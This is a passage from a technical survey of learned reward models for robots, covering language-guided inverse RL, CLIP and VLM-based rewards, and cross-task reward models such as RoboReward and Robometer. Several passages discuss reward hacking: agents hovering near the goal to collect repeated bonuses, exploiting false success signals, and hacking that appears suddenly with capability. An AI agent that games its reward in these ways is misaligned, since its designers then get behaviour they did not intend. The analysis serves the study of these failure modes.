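An instruction can also make demonstrations less ambiguous. If the person guiding the arm says "stay away from the laptop", the curve and the human probably don't matter. Hwang and colleagues found that simply adding the instruction as an input doesn't make full use of the instruction, because with few demonstrations the model still learns accidental patterns.

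Masked IRL asks a large language model which parts of the robot's state are relevant to the instruction. The state is a list of 19 numbers giving the positions and rotation of the gripper and the surrounding objects. During training, the algorithm randomly changes each number marked irrelevant and penalises the reward model if its output changes. Deleting those numbers instead worked badly when the language model chose them, probably because one mistake could remove information that the reward depended on.

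If the person says only "stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes a fuller instruction. The proposals included the right one 76% of the time. Clarifying the instruction this way raised the share of numbers listed as relevant that actually mattered from 53% to 71%, but lowered the share of relevant numbers that were listed from 91% to 88%.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on handing over a coffee mug, with 242 possible preferences about distances and the mug's orientation. On average, Fu and colleagues' approach needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. In simulation, however, the model received additional training on demonstrations of the test preferences, so those preferences still required new human data. The test on a real robot skipped this step, and the paths chosen using the learned reward fell short of the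 best available path by 45% less than those chosen with the older approach.

The language model's list can itself misspecify the reward. For "stay away from the laptop", Hwang and colleagues count a list as accurate if it contains only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then pushes the reward model to ignore the gripper's rotation, so a robot that spills the coffee by tilting the mug could receive as much reward as one that keeps the mug upright.

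*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) deals with unfamiliar objects, which Fu and colleagues left out. Suppose someone has taught a robot to pack a paintbrush, and the robot now sees modelling clay. A language model first compares the demonstrations with other paths and infers an intention, such as "pack art supplies". It then decides whether each new object plays the same role as an object from training. If the model matches the clay to the paintbrush, the robot uses the reward it learned for the paintbrush to score packing the clay, without retraining.

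GIFT was tested on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, measuring how often the reward was higher for the better of two paths. It beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching objects by appearance confused broomsticks with paintbrushes, and matching them by name confused toothbrushes with paintbrushes.

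The robot received the name of every object, but in a real kitchen it would have to identify objects from camera images. The inferred intention can also be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT cannot abstain when the intention is unclear. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" equally well, but the clay belongs in the bag only under the first. Unless the owner gives another demonstration, the language model's choice of phrase determines whether the robot earns a reward for packing the clay.

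## Rewards read off pretrained vision-language models

People have to make demonstrations and comparisons specially for the agent, but huge numbers of captioned images already exist on the web. In 2023, Baumli and colleagues tested whether a VLM trained on such images could provide rewards for any goal described in words, without further training on the agent's tasks.

### From a caption to a reward

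They used CLIP, a family of VLMs that each have two networks, one for images and one for sentences. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both networks. Training on captioned images makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions, and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The cosine similarity of an image's embedding and a sentence's embedding therefore measures how well the sentence fits the image. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

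The similarity has no natural cut-off for success. A photograph of a mug on a table fits "a mug on a shelf" fairly well, because it does contain a mug. Baumli and colleagues therefore compared the goal with a list of other goals, called negatives, using a formula known as softmax:

p(goal) = e^(s_goal/τ) / Σ e^(s_i/τ)

Here s_i is the similarity between the current image and sentence i, and the sum covers the goal and all the negatives. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect p. The reward is 1 if p is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

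Suppose the mug is on the shelf, τ is 0.02 and β is 0.8. The last column below gives each sentence's term in the sum, divided by the goal's term.

| Sentence | Similarity to the image | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| A mug on a shelf (the goal) | 0.30 | 1.000 |
| A mug on a table | 0.26 | 0.135 |
| A mug in a sink | 0.24 | 0.050 |
| A plate in a dishwasher | 0.20 | 0.007 |

The weights add up to 1.192, so p = 1/1.192 ≈ 0.84 and the robot gets the reward. If the mug stays where it is but someone adds "a cup on a shelf" to the negatives, with a similarity of 0.295, the new weight of 0.779 raises the total to 1.971. That lowers p to 0.51, and the robot gets no reward.

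### What the negatives decide

A near-synonym of the goal among the negatives makes the rule miss a real success, and a missing negative can make it reward a failure. For example, if no negative mentions a mug lying on its side, a picture of one may still fit "a mug on a shelf" better than any other sentence, and the robot gets the full reward. Choosing the negatives is therefore part of specifying the task, although a sentence is much quicker to write than a shaped reward.

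Softmax also doesn't measure how well the best sentence fits. If all four similarities in the table were 0.10 lower, p would still be 0.84. An image that matches every sentence badly can pass the test if it matches the goal better than the others.

Baumli and colleagues drew their negatives at random from a list of tasks they knew were achievable in the environment. They kept the same negatives throughout training so that the reward for a given image and goal wouldn't change. This works when the designer already has a list of goals. A household robot given an unfamiliar request would need suitable negatives for it, and Baumli and colleagues left generating them with a language model to future work.

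### Training agents on frozen CLIP models

The experiments used two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home where the agent must find an object, lift it or place it near another object. AndroidEnv is an emulated phone that the agent operates with touch gestures. The task there was to open one of ten common apps, or one from a larger set with fifty less familiar ones. A single policy took the goal as an input and started from random weights, while CLIP's weights stayed frozen. An episode ended when the CLIP reward was 1 or time ran out, so a false positive also ended it.

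As the agents earned more CLIP reward, they also earned more of the simulator's true reward on goals held out from training. CLIP's errors left a steady gap between the two, but the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. This is good evidence that rewards from a general-purpose model can train agents on many goals. It is weaker evidence against reward hacking, because it covers only the amount of training the agents received, and Pan and colleagues had found that hacking can appear suddenly as agents become more capable.

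Increasing the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the trade-off between rewarding failures and missing successes on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings. Agents trained with the more accurate models also earned more true reward.

The wording of the goal mattered too. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions usually describe pictures and rarely give commands. Baumli and colleagues could compare the wordings because they had the true reward. A designer without it would have to choose by guessing or by watching the trained agents.

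### Adapting the model, or the scenery

The year before, Fan and colleagues had adapted CLIP itself for Minecraft. They trained their model, MineCLIP, on a collection of more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos totaling 33 years. The model scores how well a sentence matches the last 16 frames of play. On the eight programmatic tasks they tested, agents trained with ordinary CLIP never succeeded. Agents trained with one version of MineCLIP hunted a cow in 84% of episodes, compared with 48% for the hand-written reward, but sheared a sheep in only 12%, compared with 52%.

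Baumli and colleagues point out that MineCLIP's score supplemented the success check on these tasks. On creative tasks, agents learned from MineCLIP's score alone. Their success rates were 92% for digging a hole and 98% for laying a carpet, but these were also measured with MineCLIP. Fan and colleagues found that MineCLIP's success labels agreed well with people's on the tasks they compared, but an agent that had learned to get high scores from MineCLIP without doing the task would also have been counted as successful.

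Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, left CLIP unchanged and altered the simulator's appearance instead. They rewarded a simulated humanoid at each step by the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the current image and of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, the trained humanoid knelt in 36% of test episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

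The humanoid also had a 100% success rate at sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. Its success rate was 64% for putting its hands on its hips, and 0% for crossing its arms and for standing on one leg. Standing with crossed arms looks much like ordinary standing, which may be why CLIP's score didn't separate the two. Standing on one leg might be physically impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. One of the researchers judged every episode, and counted it as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the episode.

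Only the largest of four CLIP models provided rewards that trained the agent to kneel, and the other three all gave a 0% success rate. However, agreement between the models' scores and human labels improved smoothly with model size. A designer who tested the reward models only by their accuracy on labelled pictures couldn't have predicted which one would be good enough to train the agent.

Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a way to filter out irrelevant parts of the image, by adding a baseline sentence such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

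R = 1 − ½‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the nearest point to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0, this reduces to the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only movement along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" affects the reward. Intermediate values usually worked best, since the line may leave out something relevant. The filter brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, but the success rates above come from agents trained without it.

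Better models won't fix every problem with this approach. Rocamonde and colleagues note that the reward will be misspecified if the sentence describing the task leaves out something the person intends, and that this is more likely for more complex tasks.

### Scoring a whole episode

A still image of a full mug can't show whether the robot spilled coffee on the way and then refilled it. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead scored a video of the whole episode, using a model trained on instructional videos of people doing everyday activities. The agent's reward was 0 until the last step, when it was the dot product of the embedding of the agent's video and the embedding of either a task description or a video demonstration.

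On three Meta-World tasks with descriptions such as "robot closing green drawer", agents trained with the video model's reward earned more than twice the true reward of agents trained by two imitation methods from a single demonstration. Replacing the video model with ordinary CLIP and scoring only the last frame made the reward useless for training.

An agent trained from a demonstration can learn incidental movements as well as the goal. In one video, the robot twirled its wrist as it opened a cabinet. The trained agent copied the twirl, missed the handle and pushed the door open near the hinge. The reward had favoured movement that looked like the demonstration, even though the style of movement may not have mattered to the user.

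GenRL (2024) combines a video-language model with a world model. It translates a text or visual prompt into target states in the world model, and the policy learns to reach them in imagined episodes. The world model's training data needs no captions, but the agent can follow a prompt only as well as the world model can represent it.

### Asking the model a question

Some VLMs can answer questions, so a designer can ask them directly whether the agent succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked Flamingo questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The model did little better than chance until they trained it further on episodes that people had labelled as successes or failures.

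In a simulated household, the retrained Flamingo model was 83% accurate on new episodes of familiar tasks, close to the 88% at which people agreed with one another. On unfamiliar tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, its accuracy fell to 59%, while a detector built specially for the household scored 50%, the same as chance. Seeing familiar tasks from a new angle reduced accuracy less. When a real robot's camera moved, Flamingo's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points on each of six tasks, while detectors trained separately for each task lost between 12 and 48 points.

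Du and colleagues used the detector's answers to choose which demonstrations a policy should imitate, and didn't train an agent to maximise them. Their results therefore show how often the detector was right about existing behaviour, but not whether an agent could learn to exploit its mistakes.

A yes or no also gives the agent no credit for partial progress. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked a VLM to estimate what percentage of a task was complete in each frame of a video. When the frames were in order, the estimates rose steadily whether or not the robot was succeeding. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames so that the model can't rely on their order. The first frame stays in place as a reference, because many videos would look just as plausible in reverse. The prompt, reproduced in *ROVER* (2025),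 includes a warning that the robot may move away from the goal and an instruction to give a negative percentage if a frame is worse than the start.

Ma and colleagues measured how well the estimates recovered the original order of frames in expert demonstrations, using a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect match. On one large robot dataset, GVL scored 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model judged each frame separately. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, the median score was 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one example with the correct percentages.

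Ma and colleagues then used GVL to weight demonstrations on seven real-robot tasks, so that the policy imitated an action more strongly if estimated progress rose after it. Success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. The two that got worse, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest ordering scores, because the camera's view from above didn't show progress clearly. They also expect trouble with tasks such as wiping or stirring, where positions recur and the frames have no unique order.

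### Comparing two pictures

A VLM can also replace the human judges in Christiano and colleagues' method by choosing which of two images is closer to the goal. RL-VLM-F (2024) trains a reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model then scores each image, so the agent can train without querying the VLM at every step.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, point out that a score for each state can't express every goal. For example, an agent travelling around a ring passes through the same positions in either direction, so a reward based only on position can't favour clockwise travel. They added a second network that compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. It outputs 1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 if the comparison is uncertain. The final reward is the average of this output and the state's score.

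The second network solves the ring problem, but it gives the same reward for a small improvement as for a large one. An agent could in principle gain reward by repeatedly approaching the goal slowly and retreating quickly. Potential-based shaping would prevent this.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues gave several models 100 pairs of images for each of ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from December 2024, chose correctly in 70–91% of pairs, depending on the task. CLIP chose correctly in at most 67% of pairs on any task, and in only 7% for opening a drawer. Gemini's labels were accurate enough to train agents on all ten tasks, and newer VLMs may well do better.

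The next table gives success rates on the four Minecraft tasks. Both VLM methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Task | Hand-written dense reward | CLIP | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 99% | 59% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 38% | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 67% | 40% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 58% | 2% | 29% | 52% |

On the six simpler tasks, VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100%. These figures are somewhat inflated for every method because they come from each run's best checkpoint, and they are noisy, with three runs per method and five test episodes per run. The advantage over the hand-written reward for milking a cow is still large. That reward credited the agent for approaching the cow and for collecting milk, but gave it little help with the steps in between.

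### Speed, small objects and camera angles

A reward model has to be fast as well as accurate, because an agent may need millions of rewards. Chen and colleagues trained networks on a VLM's labels, which took about one-twentieth as many VLM queries as querying the VLM during every episode. The networks also gave better results than direct queries, partly because training on many labels averages out some of the VLM's mistakes.

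CLIP remains attractive for its speed. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, measured about 5 milliseconds per image for CLIP and 2 seconds for a VLM that first writes a caption. At those speeds, scoring a million images one at a time would take 83 minutes with CLIP and 23 days with the VLM. Their measure of progress is

φ = 0.7 × sim(image, goal) − 0.3 × sim(image, first image)

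where sim is CLIP's cosine similarity. The second term lowers the score of images that still look like the start of the episode.

On a small test with frames from five simulated tasks, this score rose in 13 of 18 steps towards completion, compared with 12 for the best captioning method. A one-step difference is weak evidence that either is more accurate, but CLIP was 400 times faster. The captioning model sometimes described a peg as partly inserted when it was still lying on the table. When a stricter prompt allowed the reply "No actions completed" for uncertain cases, the model gave that reply for every frame.

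CLIP performed poorly on small objects. The peg was about 2 cm long and took up roughly 7 pixels in CLIP's input, less than one of the patches CLIP divides an image into. Rewording the sentence cannot recover the lost detail, so the robot would need a closer camera or a model with higher resolution.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero to existing hand-written dense rewards rather than replacing them, and a four-legged robot then learned to reach a target faster and more reliably. Reward-Zero includes a bonus for being near completion, which the agent can collect repeatedly. It therefore lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and in a task that ends on success it could encourage the agent to hover near completion, as the dense mug reward did.

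Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated in *MARVL* why CLIP gives poor rewards in Meta-World. CLIP grouped images from five tasks by camera angle instead of by task. Its score also fluctuated while a robot made steady progress on a task, and its image embeddings often matched the wrong instruction almost as well as the right one.

They addressed these faults in three steps:

1. They trained CLIP's image network further on 500 simulated images from several angles, so that its embeddings depended less on the camera.
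2. They divided each task into stages, each with its own sentence and goal image, and measured progress along the line from start to goal, much as Rocamonde and colleagues had done with sentences.
3. They recorded the scores from the first 10,000 steps of training and used them to set a threshold, below which the agent earned almost nothing.

The last step prevents the agent from accumulating small rewards for images that only vaguely match the goal. With all three steps, agents learned eight Meta-World tasks faster than with earlier VLM rewards. On pushing an object and opening a door, they also did better than with the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards. The trained image network also worked on a different simulated robot without further adjustment. However, the VLM reward only guided the agents, which still received the simulator's programmed check of whether the task was done.

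### What each new goal still requires

These methods differ more in what they need for a new goal than the phrase "a reward from a sentence" suggests.

| Method | Needed for each new goal | Preparation for the environment | How the experiments used the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with negatives | A sentence and suitable negatives | A threshold and a good prompt template | As the only reward |
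| MineCLIP | A sentence | Training on Minecraft videos | With a success check where one existed |
| CLIP on the humanoid | A sentence, and optionally a baseline | More realistic colours and a better camera angle | As the only reward |
| RoboCLIP | A sentence or one video | None if the scenes resemble the model's training videos | As the only reward in a first stage of training |
| Flamingo success detector | A question | Many episodes labelled by people | To select demonstrations |
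| GVL | A sentence, and ideally one example | A camera with a clear view | To select and weight demonstrations |
| RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L | A sentence and newly trained reward networks | Clear images of the relevant objects | As the only reward |
| Reward-Zero | A sentence describing the end state | None | Added to a hand-written dense reward |
| MARVL | A sentence and a goal image for each stage | 500 images for further training | Added to a success check |

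Some of this work can be automated. Zhou and colleagues had a language model divide the instructions into stages and an image generator draw the goals. On average, agents trained on the generated goals learned at least as well as those trained on goals people prepared, though their results varied more. The generated picture determines details that the instruction didn't specify, such as how far the drawer should open, and nobody may have checked them.

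The table leaves out other uses of the true reward. Sontakke and colleagues trained RoboCLIP agents for a fixed number of steps, then used the true reward to pick the best version. They acknowledge that this reward isn't available outside a simulator, so a person would have to watch the robot's progress and decide when to stop training.

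## Reward models trained across many robot tasks

A general-purpose VLM can recognise a drawer in a video and still misjudge whether a robot has opened it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found such mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed to estimate progress on physical tasks. They asked it to score videos of a real robot arm from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when the arm held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down.

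When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the same videos, it identified the objects correctly, including a can of green beans in the background. But it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling in the failed attempt, and its description of the successful attempt ended before the drawer opened. They suggest that the model uses partial visual evidence and fills in the rest based on how such an action usually goes.

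Training a separate reward model for every task would bring back the per-task work that VLMs were supposed to remove. Several groups have instead trained one model on scored videos of many tasks, hoping that it will also score new tasks accurately. The model takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score, so adding a new task should require only a one-sentence instruction.

### Making failures out of successes

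Reward models are hard to train across many robot tasks mainly because robot datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment contains about a million demonstrations in which people show 22 kinds of robot how to do tasks correctly. A reward model trained only on these videos could fit them perfectly by giving every video the highest score.

Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from videos of robots succeeding. Sometimes they kept the video and changed the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot on the stove has failed if the instruction was to clean the pot, and has partly succeeded if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. This reverses hindsight experience replay, which changes the goal so that a failed attempt counts as a success. In other cases, they kept the instruction and cut the video short, for example while the pepper was still in the gripper.

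One scale applies to every task:

1. No success: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. Minimal progress: there is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
3. Partial completion: there is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
4. Near completion: the result misses one minor requirement.
5. Perfect completion: the final state meets every requirement.

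OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did much of the labelling. It described each video and planned instructions for which the video would deserve scores from 1 to 4. A smaller language model wrote out the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them and rejected those that didn't fit. Lee and colleagues also added recordings, many of them of real failures, from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at a wide range of tasks. The full training set had 45,072 pairs of episodes and scores. They used it to train two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM from Alibaba. The resulting models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

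### Pass or fail, or a score out of five

They chose a five-point progress score after comparing it with a yes-or-no success reward on three simulated tasks. For each format, they trained a VLM to predict the simulator's labels from video, then used its predictions to improve a robot policy. Policies learned almost as fast from predicted progress as from the simulator's true success signal, but much more slowly from predicted success. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

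The true signal in this comparison was also binary, so binary rewards can work well when they are correct, but they seem hard to predict. One likely reason is that a mistake produces a larger error. Mistaking a near miss for a success changes a binary reward from 0 to 1, but a five-point score only from 4 to 5.

### How accurate the scores are

The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. A person checked every label. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models and measured the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

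| Model | Error overall | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, without the extra training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The overall column probably overstates how well the top two models perform. GPT-5 mini helped write and check most of the labels, and the people who verified them could see its reasoning. RoboReward was trained on labels made the same way. People assigned the RoboArena scores, and on that data GPT-5 mini does slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboReward 8B still ranks first on RoboArena, but its advantage over the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B falls from 0.227 overall to 0.079. RoboArena supplies more than a third of the episodes but counts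 as only one of 23 equally weighted groups in the overall error.

Accuracy also varies a lot between sets of videos. RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on only RoboArena and unaltered successes, its overall error rose from 1.032 to 1.450, presumably because it had learned to give high scores to almost anything outside RoboArena. Adding the changed instructions lowered the error to 1.075, and adding the shortened videos as well lowered it to 0.845. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the test set contains both kinds of artificial failure. On RoboArena alone, all three versions had an error of about 0.8.

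### From better scores to better policies

On the three simulated tasks, reward models that were more accurate on recorded episodes tended to produce more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is more encouraging than Rocamonde and colleagues' results with CLIP, where accuracy didn't predict which models could train an agent.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks absent from their reward model's training data. The arm started with a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise. The learning algorithm, DSRL, improves this policy by learning which noise to start from. Only the source of the reward differed between runs.

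| Source of the reward | Move the monkey onto the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so RoboReward's drawer result is only two successes short of the human result. On the monkey task, the difference between RoboReward and Gemini is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Human rewards were still better on both tasks, but a person had to judge every training episode.

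### Learning from comparisons

Artificial failures can't cover everything that goes wrong on a real robot. Labs have plenty of recordings of real failures, but they are hard to score. If a robot picks up a mug, drops it and pushes it around the table, it is unclear how much progress each frame shows. It is much easier to decide that the attempt was worse than a successful one.

*Robometer*, published in March 2026, uses such comparisons to train a 4-billion-parameter model, also based on Qwen3-VL. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

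loss = progress loss + comparison loss + success loss

The progress loss applies mainly to successful demonstrations. The target for frame t of a video with T frames is t/T, so a frame halfway through has a target of 0.5. For the comparison loss, the model receives an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. The success loss trains the model to recognise when the task is complete.

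The comparisons come from three sources:

- A better and a worse attempt at the same task, such as a demonstration and a real failure.
- Videos of two different tasks, where the one that doesn't match the instruction also gets a progress target of 0.
- A successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards.

If a video shows a robot carrying a mug to a shelf, a rewound copy might show the frames at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through, then those at 60% and 40% again. The progress targets rise and fall with the frames, which trains the model to lower its progress estimate when a robot undoes its work. Removing the rewound videos hurt the model's ability to rank attempts more than removing either of the other two kinds of comparison.

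The model can also process both videos together, whereas the Bradley-Terry approach scores each separately. Processing them together raised the model's ranking score from 0.33 to 0.64.

The training set has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulations. The researchers didn't need new human comparisons to build it, but they did have to judge where tasks ended, because recordings often continue after the robot has finished. They watched ten videos from each source to decide where the task usually ended.

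They tested the models on new videos from three universities. The first column of results in the table gives the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The second shows how well each model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. This score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.

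| Model | Progress in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A good reward needs more than a high score in the first column. Trained with only the progress loss, Robometer scored 0.93 in the first column and 0.31 in the second. That version followed successful attempts very well but often failed to rank them above unsuccessful ones. The second column matters more because a robot fails most of the time early in training.

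### When the robot picks up the wrong object

The researchers also used Robometer to improve a real robot's policy as it practised taking a bowl out of a dish rack and putting it on a cluttered table. When the reward model classified an attempt as successful, the episode ended, and people only had to reset the scene. In about 45 minutes, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B.

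*Robometer* attributes the difference to RoboReward often giving the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. During training, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success signals were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. A false success signal rewarded the wrong behaviour and ended the episode before the robot could reach the bowl.

In a second test, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. The robot often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a 5 and moved the robot on to the lid stage.

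The reward formula in the bowl task also avoids the hovering problem from the mug example. Until the reward model detects success, each step's reward is −1 plus a progress score between 0 and 1. This is never positive, so a robot gains nothing by waiting close to the goal. It can still gain if the reward model wrongly detects success, which is why the 45 errors mattered so much.

### Each paper's own model comes first

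Robometer's results don't settle which model is better, because the tests suit Robometer. RoboReward learned to score whole episodes, but the table above evaluates it frame by frame. Robo-Dopamine normally receives a picture of the finished task, but the researchers left this out to give every model the same information. The robot experiments used RoboReward 4B instead of 8B, although 4B had ranked attempts slightly better. GVL did much better on one dataset in Ma and colleagues' own tests, which used a different VLM and different videos.

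A version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75 on RoboRewardBench, a benchmark that favors RoboReward. RoboReward 4B had an error of 0.85, and RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.67.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, compared Robometer and RoboReward 8B with their own progress model on simulated manipulation tasks. The starting policy had a 55.6% success rate. Training raised it to 58.9% with their model and 57.4% with Robometer, but lowered it to 53.4% with RoboReward 8B. Training with the simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, so there was little room to improve. They trained one policy for each reward, and differences of a few percentage points could easily change in another training run.

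In all three papers, the researchers' own reward model performs best in the main comparison. The strongest evidence that these models are useful is therefore the improvement over the starting policy on real robots, which doesn't depend on how the researchers set up the competing models.

### What other models learn from

Other reward models differ mainly in how they learn to recognise when a task is going wrong. *ReWiND* (2025) introduced the rewound videos that Robometer uses. Its network is much smaller than Robometer's and was designed to learn from a few demonstrations, which may partly explain its poor ranking score when trained on a million videos. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) compares two frames and predicts how far the task has moved forwards or backwards between them. For each new task, it needs a picture of the finished task and further training on an example, so a sentence describing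 the goal is not enough.

Wu and colleagues used the order of frames in successful videos as their only source of labels, assuming that later frames show more progress. This takes almost no labeling effort, but a robot that pauses for five seconds is labeled as making progress. They used these labels to train separate models to estimate progress, compare two frames and detect completion.

The extra training helped only modestly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the progress model's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the untrained VLM. If the test frames were spread evenly through the videos, as the training frames were, always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 0.27. Accuracy at detecting completion rose from 69.2% to 69.4% with training. The sum of the three models' outputs was a worse reward than any one of them alone.

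Even so, the progress model was useful for choosing which of its own attempts a real robot should imitate. Success rates rose on all four tasks that Wu and colleagues tried, and the rate for opening a drawer rose from 47% to 62%. When the untrained VLM chose the attempts, the success rate for the drawer fell to 18%. However, the untrained VLM's choices led to a higher success rate than the progress model's for pulling a tissue from a box (95% compared with 88%).

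Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, also used only successful demonstrations, but scored movement instead of progress. Their model predicts how the scene's embedding would change over the next moment if the task were going well. It then compares this with the actual change:

reward = c × m − 0.3(1 − m)

Here c is the cosine similarity between the two changes, and m is the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger. A robot that moves exactly as predicted gets a reward of 1, and one that moves in the right direction but half as far gets 0.35. Moving the predicted distance in the opposite direction gets −1. If the robot stays still when it should be moving, m is close to 0 and the reward is about −0.3, even right next to the goal, where a progress reward would stay high.

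Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking and improved policies, including on four tabletop tasks with a real robot. A possible weakness is that a robot could receive a low reward for a good method that no demonstrator used, because its movements would differ from the prediction.

Rewound videos are limited in a different way, because real mistakes rarely look like successes in reverse. A dropped bottle falls and rolls away, while a rewound video might show it gliding back to where it came from. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and marked the frames where something went wrong. The progress target falls during a mistake and rises again as the robot recovers.

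Their own model for these tasks, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames because two stages of a task can look the same. If an image fits both 20% and 80% progress, many models would output the average, 50%, which matches neither stage. REMORA outputs whichever likely value is closer to its previous estimate. It tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model that also learned from marked stages.

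Labelled mistakes are still scarce. The dataset's parcel recordings contain 18, which last about 15 seconds in total. Every episode also ends in success, so the benchmark can test whether a model detects setbacks but not permanent failures.

| Model | Main training signal | Source of failures or setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | A score for the whole episode | Changed instructions, shortened videos and some real failures |
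| Robometer | Progress and comparisons | Real failures, rewound videos and videos of other tasks |
| ReWiND | Progress in a few demonstrations | Rewound videos |
| Robo-Dopamine | Change in progress between frames | Frames in reverse order |
| Large Reward Models | The order of frames | None |
| Dream2Reward | Changes seen in successful demonstrations | None |
| REMORA | Stages and mistakes marked by people | Real mistakes followed by recovery |

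### What "general" covers so far

The evidence that these models generalize is strongest for short manipulation tasks, such as moving an object, opening a drawer or folding a towel. On these tasks, the models can score attempts at instructions they haven't seen, in new rooms and from new camera angles. Robometer also improved policies on a robot arm that wasn't in its training data. One model can replace many hand-written rewards for tasks of this kind.

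The scores are still unreliable. When used to detect failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks, Robometer caught 77% of failures on average but also wrongly flagged 30% of successes. Further training on a dataset of robot failures raised its ranking score on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80, so a general model can perform much worse than a specialised one.

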